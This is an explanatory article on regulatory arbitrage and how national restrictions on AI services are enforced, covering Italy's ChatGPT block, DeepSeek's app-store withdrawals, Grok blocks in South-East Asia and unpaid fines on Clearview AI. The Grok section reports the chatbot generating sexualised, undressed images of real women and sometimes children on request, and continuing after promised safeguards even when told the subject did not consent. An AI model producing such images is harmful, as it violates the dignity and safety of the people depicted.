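# Regulatory arbitrage and the enforcement of national restrictions on AI deployment

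## What a national AI rule can reach, and how companies get around it

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how to do something so that a less demanding law applies. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with light safety rules, and a bookmaker can take bets from an island where betting is legal. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) have similar choices. A chatbot can answer people in Rome from a data centre on another continent, the company behind it may have no office or bank account in Italy, and some AI models are files that anyone can download and copy. Governments have still banned AI services, fined the companies behind them and set conditions on their sale. How much these measures achieve depends a good deal on whom the government can compel and what that person or company has to lose.

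### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes between two powers that are both called "jurisdiction" in everyday speech. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make its law apply to people and conduct, sometimes including conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel compliance or punish violations through courts, police or other officials.

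States have extended their power to prescribe rules well beyond their borders. *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (Ryngaert, 2015) recounts that American courts accepted in 1945 that US competition law could cover foreign conduct with effects in the United States, and that the European Court of Justice took a similar step in 1988 for foreign companies that sold directly into the European Community. The European Union (EU) later required foreign airlines to surrender emissions allowances for entire flights that took off or landed in Europe, including the miles flown outside it. Other governments objected, and some passed laws forbidding their companies to cooperate. The rules on enforcement are "far stricter" (Ryngaert, 2015). In general, a state's officials cannot seize money or switch off a server in another country unless that country agrees.

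The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes broad use of the EU's power to prescribe rules. It covers AI systems that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and some systems whose output is used in the EU, as Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. It also requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative established in the EU, which gives regulators someone to deal with on their own territory.

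A French case from 2000 is still the standard example of how widely the two powers can differ. Yahoo!, a Californian company, ran an American auction site where users sold Nazi memorabilia, and people in France could visit it. Two French associations sued in Paris, where such sales are illegal. In May 2000 the court ordered Yahoo! to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo! replied that no technique would let it comply fully, so the court asked three experts. They estimated that Yahoo! could identify about 70 percent of its users in France, which it already did to show them advertisements in French. Two of the three thought that asking visitors to the auctions for their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90 percent. In November the court gave Yahoo! three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

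After a French court applied French law to Yahoo!, the company asked a US federal court to declare the orders unenforceable and won in 2001 on free-speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, ordered the case dismissed in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006) without settling the free-speech question. But most of its judges thought collecting a penalty in the United States was "extremely unlikely" in any event, because American courts do not enforce foreign fines.

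The French court never imposed a penalty, but it got much of what it wanted. In early 2001 Yahoo! banned auctions of items that glorify hateful groups, though copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins stayed on sale. The company insisted that it had its own reasons for the ban. The timing suggests that the court's orders mattered, and Yahoo! had every reason to deny it, but its motive is hard to determine. The orders had a clearer effect on the local subsidiary, Yahoo! France, whose business was in France. It complied "in large measure", and the court was satisfied. The two associations kept the orders in place so that they could enforce them in France if the parent company resumed its earlier practices.

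### Four responses to a rule

The legal literature on arbitrage developed around taxes and finance. Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, describes parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment by restructuring the deal to lower its regulatory cost while keeping its economics roughly the same. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, uses much the same idea and finds that scholars have applied it in various settings since 1997.

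A company can meet this definition without crossing a border. For example, it could add a human reviewer to an automated system and argue that the result is no longer an AI system under the AI Act, even if the reviewer nearly always accepts the machine's advice. Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", something between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, because it follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. They admit that they have little documentation of companies doing this under the AI Act so far, and they rely on older examples from other industries.

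The internet made it easier to choose a different country's law. In *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Froomkin (1996) applied the term "regulatory arbitrage" to people who escape a domestic rule they dislike by communicating or trading under a foreign one. His usage is looser than Fleischer's because it includes users who plainly break the law at home. It helps to distinguish four responses to a national restriction on AI.

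**The company moves.** In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome may take their work to a more permissive country, though he gives no example of one that has. A company can also change its legal arrangements without physically moving. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* cites Facebook, which changed its terms and conditions to reduce the exposure of its user data to European privacy law. Moving does little to avoid a rule like the AI Act, which applies because of where the customers are.

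**The company stays abroad and serves the country's users from there.** Froomkin described offshore bookmakers who were already taking bets over the internet, by credit card or electronic cash. To catch a bettor, the home government would have to intercept the message, trace the payment or get help from the bookmaker's government, which was unlikely to give it if the betting was legal there. An AI company does not need to set up an offshore branch, because it can serve foreign customers from the machines it already uses for everyone else.

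**Users get around the rule themselves.** In 1993 a Canadian judge banned publication of anything about the murder trial of Karla Homolka. Within days Canadians had opened an internet discussion group that carried foreign press reports. When some universities deleted the group from their computers, their students read it on foreign ones. Canada prosecuted people who handed out photocopies and videotapes, but as far as Froomkin could tell it prosecuted nobody for distributing the same material electronically. Today a user would probably use a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country so that the user appears to be there.

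**The company leaves the market or never enters it.** It may do this by geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in the country. This works as a ban, except on users who disguise their location, but it doesn't give the country a safer product if that is what the government wanted.

Froomkin expected most national censorship on the internet to fail and most other regulation to survive. He thought income tax fairly safe, because employers report what they pay, and he saw little threat to the regulation of physical goods. He conceded that governments could still make a forbidden technique harder to use, and that fewer people would then use it. This matters for AI bans, because a block that a determined student can defeat in five minutes may still keep out most of the population.

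Companies are also limited in how far they can get around national rules. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* stresses the "bundling" of laws and resources, meaning that a company that wants a country's engineers, investors and customers generally has to accept its laws too. A company that the public sees as cheating may also provoke a stricter rule.

### From the model to the user

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run it as a service, someone has to load the weights onto suitable computers, answer users' requests and usually collect payment. The company that develops a model or system and offers it to others is its provider, and a person or organisation that puts it to use is a deployer. Companies that stand between provider and user are intermediaries. A government that wants to stop a service can try to intervene at any of these steps or with any of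 these parties.

| Link | Who controls it | What a government could order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the model | Change the model's behaviour, withhold it, or geoblock the country |
| Weights | The developer, or a website that offers the file | Take the file down or limit who may receive it |
| Computing host | A cloud or data-centre company | Stop running the model for a particular customer |
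| Programming interface, through which other software sends requests to the model | The provider or a reseller | Check who the customers are and close accounts |
| App store | The company that runs the store | Remove the app from the national version of the store |
| Payment | Banks and card networks | Refuse payments to a class of sellers (payment blocking) |
| Network | Internet access companies | Stop customers from reaching a site (network blocking) |
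| Device | The maker of the device or its operating system; the user | Refuse to run the software; stop using it |

One company often controls several of these links. A provider that keeps its weights secret and runs its own interface can cut off a whole country by itself, so an order to that company may be enough if it obeys. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the model and, with a good enough computer, run it without a host, an app store or further payment.

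Internet access companies and banks matter for enforcement because they are often in the country when everything else an AI service depends on is abroad. An access company has cables and customers there, and a foreign card network works with domestic banks. The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider and assigns others to deployers, importers and distributors, so a government that wants an access company or a bank to act against an AI service will generally need some other law.

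### Holding the intermediary responsible

The theory behind such orders predates the commercial internet. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who neither committed the misconduct nor chiefly profited from it, but could have prevented it. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as accountants who can refuse to sign false accounts.

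*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability. First, the misconduct must be serious, and such that no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer can deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason of its own to prevent the misconduct. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper.

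Foreign AI services often meet the condition about penalties, because a fine that nobody can collect deters very little. The condition about alternatives is much harder to satisfy. If a cloud company drops an offending customer under an order and the customer rents computers elsewhere the next day, the order has interrupted the service for only a day. Such an order works better against a chokepoint, an intermediary that most offenders need and cannot easily replace. Payment networks are the obvious candidate, because a few of them handle most card payments and a seller that loses them has few other ways to charge ordinary customers.

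Economists reach a similar conclusion through the idea of the "least cost avoider", which Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains as the party best able to minimise the costs of a harm. It discusses the idea in connection with the security company Cloudflare and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. Suppose ten thousand people in a country use a forbidden service anonymously and the seller is out of reach. Investigating each user would be extremely expensive. One order to a company they all depend on may cost far less, even counting the company's expenses and the disruption to lawful customers it cuts off by mistake. The order could be more expensive, however, if the company had to inspect everything its customers do.

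How much a gatekeeper must inspect depends on what kind of gatekeeper it is. Zittrain uses Kraakman's distinction between "bouncers", who turn away people who fail a simple test, and "chaperones", who watch a client's conduct over a long relationship. A bank with a list of banned sellers is a bouncer. A cloud company that has to work out whether a customer's model is producing illegal images is closer to a chaperone, and its task is more expensive and more prone to mistakes than the bank's.

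Liability can also discourage intermediaries from monitoring what they carry. In 1991 an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor of what its subscribers posted and found it not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter. Four years later another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards and advertised itself as family-friendly. Congress overrode that result in 1996, but anyone who drafts a duty for hosts or app stores still has to avoid penalizing those that screen. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics can guide a form of platform liability that preserves the platforms' social benefits, and they think this is more urgent as AI gives bad actors unpredictable opportunities.

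Sometimes no gatekeeper is left. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain judged that the loss had no practical effect on the use of such software, because the newest programs let users exchange files without a central service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn to software developers and to the devices that run the software. A downloaded AI model presents much the same problem.

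### When evasion pays

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choices of governments and companies as a sequential "local game". A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to foreign conduct with domestic effects. Finally, companies may withdraw.

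The game can end in four ways. The government may decide against local regulation because it sees little harm, finds enforcement too expensive or has come under the industry's influence. Companies may comply and adapt their products, which is more likely when evasion costs more than compliance or when they fear a harsher response later. Some may comply while others evade, so that unlawful products stay on sale and compliant companies bear costs that their rivals avoid. Or companies may leave, as Google did in China when it faced censorship laws.

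Mixed compliance is the outcome to watch for in AI because it can persist for years without anyone choosing it as a policy. Lancieri and colleagues trace it to governments that lack the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, especially where enforcement needs help from abroad. Their deliberately simple model, as they summarise it, includes moves only by governments and companies, so it leaves out users with virtual private networks and card networks that drop sellers. They also describe a "global game" in which countries compete for AI business. It can lead to coexisting national regimes, harmonisation, one large market's rules becoming everyone's (the "Brussels effect"), or separate national markets. They expect fragmentation, with cooperation in selected areas.

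The company's choice between complying and evading comes down to a rough inequality. Evasion pays when

*gain from evading > sanction × chance that a regulator both imposes and collects it.*

The following figures are an illustration. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, and the Act's largest fixed-sum maximum fine is €35 million. With these as the gain and the sanction, evasion pays if the combined chance is below about 1.1 percent. Now suppose that a regulator has a 20 percent chance of catching and fining an offender. A company with ample assets in the EU would have to pay, so its expected loss is €7 million, and it should comply. For a company with no assets there, put the chance of collection at 2 percent. The combined chance falls to 0.4 percent and the expected loss to €140,000, which is less than the cost of compliance.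 The regulator would have to raise the fine to €100 million before this second company broke even. (The AI Act reserves its €35 million maximum for practices that it prohibits outright, so the example if anything exaggerates the deterrent.)

On these terms, a ban is harder to enforce than a condition, because a company that ignores a ban keeps all its profit from the country, while one that ignores a condition saves only the cost of meeting it. If that profit is €10 million and the fine is €35 million, a company expects to gain from ignoring the ban unless the overall chance of being fined exceeds about 29 percent.

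The government can also change this calculation if it can threaten something other than a fine. If the company with no EU assets also faces a 10 percent chance of losing its card payments, which would cost it €5 million in profit, its expected loss rises by €500,000 to €640,000. Complying for €400,000 then becomes cheaper.

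## National blocks on chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

A provider that expects never to pay a foreign fine may still care about losing a country's users. Between 2023 and 2026, several governments restricted ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI; DeepSeek, from a Chinese company of the same name; or Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. News reports called all of these measures bans, but different parties cut off access. OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy, DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores, and internet providers in South-East Asia blocked Grok. How easily people got around each block depended largely on who had cut off access.

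### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante objected to the leak, to OpenAI's training on personal data without a clear legal basis, and to the lack of an age check. It ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. This was in effect a ban, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type.

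OpenAI carried out the block itself by geoblocking Italian internet addresses. Visitors saw a notice, quoted in ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought*, that the company had disabled ChatGPT "at the request of the Italian Garante".

OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. According to documents that Fortune (2023) saw, it expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022 but more than $1 billion by 2024. Four percent of the 2022 figure is less than $1.2 million, so the €20 million limit applied, which was most of that year's expected revenue. OpenAI probably worried more about other countries following Italy. It had no recognised European establishment yet, so the privacy authority of each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could act against it separately.

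OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, and its managers met the authority's board by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had met those seven. The company had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training and let people object. It had to correct false statements that ChatGPT produced about a person or, where that was technically impossible, erase the person's data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, only their consent or its own "legitimate interest". People in Italy would also have to state their age. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and produce a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May.

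ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April 2023. OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to give users throughout the EU a new form for objecting to training on their data, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). In a statement reported by ANSA (2023), the Garante acknowledged that some of the new information OpenAI provided in response to its order also went to people outside Europe.

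OpenAI complied less fully with the requirement to run an information campaign, which fell due after ChatGPT returned to Italy. In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to carry out the campaign. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for 18 months, so the Garante could no longer offer to lift a block in exchange for compliance.

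A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court held that the Garante lost its power to decide the case in February 2024, when Ireland's privacy authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as a main establishment in the European Economic Area. A company with such an establishment answers to the host country's privacy authority for its cross-border use of data.

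OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the data leak and six days before the Italian order. The court made no finding about its motive, and a company expecting to grow so fast had good reasons to want an Irish office anyway. But the change in corporate structure put a different regulator in charge, which is the result companies seek through regulatory arbitrage. It may also have delayed payment of any fine for a long time. The privacy group noyb calculated that large firms had paid only 0.6 percent of the fines Ireland's authority had imposed on them, with billions of euros still under appeal.

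### What happened in Italy during the four weeks

The block began without warning, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

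*effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison after − comparison before).*

This removes anything that affected all three countries alike. It gives a wrong answer if something besides the ban affected only some of them.

Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a developer published a "release", a version of a program that is ready for others to install, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, this chance averaged 2.4 percent, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included about 960 such users in Italy, so this means about two dozen fewer releases over two days. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Total activity and two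 broader measures of output showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly among users without an affiliation.

A year later, the economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which covered 36,374 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and used nine measures of the quantity, quality and complexity of work. This time the ban seemed to help less experienced developers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later), who were about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two days. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, though over four days they were less likely to close "issues" (a project's reports of bugs and other tasks). The earlier result for releases still held but now appeared in a footnote.

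Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took time to repair, or had distracted them. The timing of Easter is another possible explanation. Between the two weeks, the share of newer users active on a given day fell by 1.9 percentage points in the comparison countries and rose by about half a point in Italy, so most of the apparent Italian gain comes from a decline elsewhere. The days after the ban were in the week before Easter, when most schools and universities in Spain close, and newer accounts probably include many students.

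A check for seasonal effects found none in activities where ChatGPT is no use, such as creating a wiki page, but these activities are rare, so the test is weak. In a comparison of developers who worked on the same projects, the estimate for newer users was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Both papers also looked for signs of evasion. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened there without the ban, based on data from other EU countries. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) were 52 points above the estimate on Google's scaled index, and over the week they averaged 21 points above it. Use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, hardly changed through ordinary entry points but rose by about 10 percent through bridges, which are unlisted and harder to detect.

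Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, found the same interest in evasion. Of the 25 searches whose association with ChatGPT rose fastest in Italy, 11 mentioned VPNs. Another was for "pizzagpt", a website that an Italian developer had built to pass people's questions to OpenAI's models. From 15,005 posts on X, they concluded that such bans are probably ineffective as well as unpopular.

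This evidence better supports the claim that Italy's ban was unpopular than the claim that it was ineffective. Bolici and colleagues selected posts using keywords such as "VPN" and "block", and people who post about a ban are unlikely to be typical of everyone it affects. A search for a VPN does not show that the person used one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use. They point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. Nobody has measured what share of Italy's ChatGPT users kept access.

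Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared the shares of Italian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent, according to Mirova's summary of the same title. A four-week ban on a chatbot that many employees could still reach hardly explains a gap that large. Investors may have expected the ban to last, or other restrictions to follow.

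### DeepSeek and the app stores, 2025

People in Italy had been able to use DeepSeek's website since November 2023. The company released a mobile app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to say what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored them in China. ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025) reported that the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January. DeepSeek had withdrawn it voluntarily.

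The two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Garante found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data.

DeepSeek's answer was legally weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. It was more accurate about the practical position, since the Garante had no obvious way to make a company in Hangzhou obey. Opanasenko reported in *Italy blocks Chinese chatbot DeepSeek* that the web version remained available after the app was gone.

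DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian regulator. The AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law, opened a case in 2025 because the chatbot did not clearly warn users that it could produce false information. DeepSeek attended a hearing that September and offered commitments, which the AGCM made binding in December. Under these commitments, described in PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), DeepSeek must keep a warning in Italian below the chat box, add another to answers on medical, legal or financial topics, and show Italian terms of service to visitors with Italian internet addresses. It also promised to invest in reducing errors, but it only has to report that it has taken the measures, not that errors fell. If it breaks its commitments, the AGCM can fine it up to €10 million and, after repeated breaches, suspend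 its business for up to 30 days.

DeepSeek shows Italian terms to Italian visitors, so it obviously serves Italy, whatever it told the Garante. Cost probably explains much of the difference in its behaviour. DeepSeek could add a banner almost for free, but changing what data it kept and where, which the Garante had asked about, would be far more expensive.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop its unlawful transfers of German users' data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. It did neither, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 requires a platform to consider such a notice and decide promptly what to do, but the platform may disagree with it. The notice still puts some pressure on the platform, which can lose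 its protection from liability for clearly illegal content if it knows about the content and leaves it up. It is harder for a store to judge whether an app's data transfers are illegal than whether a photograph is.

South Korea's privacy commission got DeepSeek to change how it handled users' data. The company appointed a representative in the country, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the commission's recommendation. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The data included what people typed, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the typed text in April and revised its privacy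 policy for Korean users, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

Other governments restricted only their own staff. Taiwan announced a ban on DeepSeek in government departments on 3 February 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices the next day, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025). Such rules are easy to enforce because the government controls the devices and can discipline the people who use them. None of these measures affected people who downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on their own computers.

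### Grok, 2026

Governments objected to the images Grok produced. From late December 2025, users of X, which belongs to xAI, asked the chatbot to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Indonesia announced a temporary block on 10 January 2026. Malaysia followed on 11 January, after its communications regulator had asked X and xAI for safeguards and received replies that relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The Philippines announced a block a few days later. The governments of these countries ordered internet providers to block access to Grok.

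The blocks were incomplete from the start. The Guardian reported that people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok, and an automated reply from the chatbot's account on X described the Malaysian block as easy to avoid with a VPN or a change of settings. A chatbot is not a reliable source on this, but the description fits a common, simple method of network blocking. Grok was also available inside X, which the governments had not blocked.

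xAI had already limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, before any country blocked it. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would geoblock the generation of such images where they were illegal. The South-East Asian governments can claim only part of the credit. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the day of X's statement.

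The three governments restored access to Grok after xAI or X gave them assurances about safeguards. The Philippines did so on about 21 January, although some reports give 23 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Indonesia acted on a letter from X that listed the company's new measures, and it reserved the right to block Grok again.

These assurances may not have been reliable at first. Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States tested Grok after the 14 January announcement and again late in the month. Most of their requests still produced sexualised images, even when they told the chatbot that the person shown did not consent. They did not test it in the three countries that had blocked it, so Grok may have produced fewer such images there.

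The British and European investigations could lead to heavier penalties. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from the service, or internet providers to block it. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Commission could pursue it much more easily than the Garante could pursue DeepSeek.

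### Why network blocks leak

Internet providers commonly block a site through the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into numerical addresses. When a customer looks up a blocked site, the provider's DNS server returns no address or a false one. Customers can get around this by switching to another DNS service, which takes a minute in the settings of most phones.

For a stricter block, an internet provider can refuse to carry traffic to the service's IP address. But thousands of sites may share one address, so this risks blocking lawful sites too, and the service can move to a new address. The provider can also inspect the start of each connection, where the site's name usually travels unencrypted. This requires more equipment, and newer encryption hides the name.

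A VPN defeats all these methods, because the access company sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. A VPN also defeats simple geoblocking by the provider, but the provider can make evasion harder by checking the phone numbers on users' accounts or the countries that issued their payment cards. A provider that wants to exclude a country can therefore do it more thoroughly than that country's access companies can.

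Good evidence on evasion comes from the many American states that require pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub responded in many of these states by blocking users there, while its rival XVideos largely ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in the affected states with synthetic controls based on other states. After three months, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than in the controls, while searches for XVideos were 48 percent higher and searches for VPNs 24 percent higher.

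These percentages are measured from different baselines, so they do not show how many of Pornhub's visitors went to XVideos and how many gave up. Searches are also an imperfect guide to visits, because regular users may type in an address directly. But the figures suggest that people can avoid a law by switching to a less scrupulous competitor as well as by using a VPN. The same could easily happen with chatbots, because a user who finds one blocked has many others to choose from.

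Some legislators now want to restrict VPNs themselves. After Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, the Swiss company Proton reported that British sign-ups for its VPN had risen by more than 1,400 percent. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted for an amendment that would stop companies from providing VPNs to children. Legislators in Wisconsin considered requiring pornographic sites to block visitors who use VPNs, but dropped the idea.

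Supporters argue that an age check does little if a child can avoid it with a free app. Opponents reply that businesses rely on VPNs for security and that some people need them for their safety. A website also cannot tell which VPN users are in Wisconsin, so it might have to refuse all of them. And many VPN companies are abroad. A government would have to block those that ignored its law, using the same imperfect methods that led people to use VPNs.

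### Whether a leaky block is useless

If a government wants to keep everyone away from a service, widespread evasion means that the block has failed. A government that wants the provider to change the service needs much less. It has to take away enough users, for long enough, that changing costs the provider less than staying blocked. Roughly, a provider should comply when

*cost of complying < monthly profit from the country × share of users lost × months blocked.*

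Suppose a provider earns €500,000 a month from its chatbot in a country and expects a block to last a year. If 40 percent of users get around the block, the provider loses €3.6 million. It should therefore accept a condition that costs €1 million to avoid the block, unless more than about 83 percent of users would get around it. This calculation leaves out how other countries might react. The provider has more reason to comply if it fears they will copy the block, and less if it fears they will copy the condition.

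Italy's block on ChatGPT is the best example of how a national block can get a company to make changes even when users try to evade it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, made OpenAI's return depend on specific changes, and OpenAI made most of them within weeks even though many Italians were trying to get around the block. South Korea also got changes from DeepSeek by stopping only new downloads. The Grok blocks are weaker evidence, because xAI was under pressure from larger markets at the same time.

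In all three cases, however, the provider gave up little that was central to its business. The Garante had challenged OpenAI's legal basis for training its models on people's data, but OpenAI could meet the regulator's condition by citing a different basis and did not have to stop the training.

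## Fines on companies with no local presence: Clearview AI and 4chan

OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get its Italian users back, but Clearview AI has no European users to lose. The company, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from public websites into a database and sells searches of it, mainly to American police. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from. Many of the people in the database live in Europe, but regulators there have no service to block. They can only fine the company and order it to delete the data.

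### Five fines on Clearview

Five data protection authorities fined Clearview between 2022 and 2024 for collecting and using the photographs unlawfully.

| Country | Announced | Amount | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Ignored the decision; unpaid |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Appealed; still in court |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
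| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the first decision | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid |

PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts Clearview's total fines at about €100 million. The company appealed only in Britain, and elsewhere it neither paid nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider. Clearview's database held about 20 billion images when Britain fined the company in 2022. By late 2025 it reportedly held more than 60 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations*.

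Guido Scorza, then a board member of the Garante (Italy's data protection authority), told a privacy conference in 2025 that Clearview "disappeared" and never answered the Garante's notices about its decision. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said it was as if the enforcement had never happened, because no international convention obliges anyone to carry out an Italian decision against an American company. He called the existing international tools "completely useless" for this purpose. The Garante had also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU. The AI Act contains a similar requirement, but such requirements have little effect on a company that ignores the regulator.

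Clearview maintains that European privacy law does not apply to it because it has no base in Europe and sells only to police and security agencies elsewhere. Having no base is a poor defence, because the GDPR covers even a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. Clearview's argument that it serves only foreign police and security agencies turned out to be much stronger, at least for a while.

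### What the British ruling decided

In October 2023 a British tribunal cancelled the £7.5 million fine. It accepted that Clearview's activities had the necessary connection with people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover work for Clearview's customers, which were all foreign law enforcement and security agencies or their contractors.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from that tribunal, reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, won three of its four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law still applied to Clearview even though it sold to foreign agencies. Lawyers at 5 Essex Chambers explain that a state's immunity covers people exercising its sovereign authority but does not extend to commercial activity. The Upper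 Tribunal also held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain.

Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported that the company denied that its technology monitors behaviour and argued that an order to delete data could end its business. That warning is hard to reconcile with its record in the rest of Europe, where it has stayed in business by not obeying similar orders.

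If the ICO wins again, the case returns to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether £7.5 million is the right amount. Clearview could appeal that decision too. If the fine were upheld, the ICO would have a debt that a British court could enforce against property in Britain, but Clearview seems to have none. The Upper Tribunal ruled on prescriptive jurisdiction, which is whether British law covers what Clearview does. Seizing money from an American bank account is a matter of enforcement jurisdiction, and the ICO would need an American court to do it.

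### Going after the executives

The Dutch authority announced in 2024 that it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. On 28 October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and section 63 of Austria's data protection act provides for up to a year in prison for certain violations committed for unlawful gain or to harm someone.

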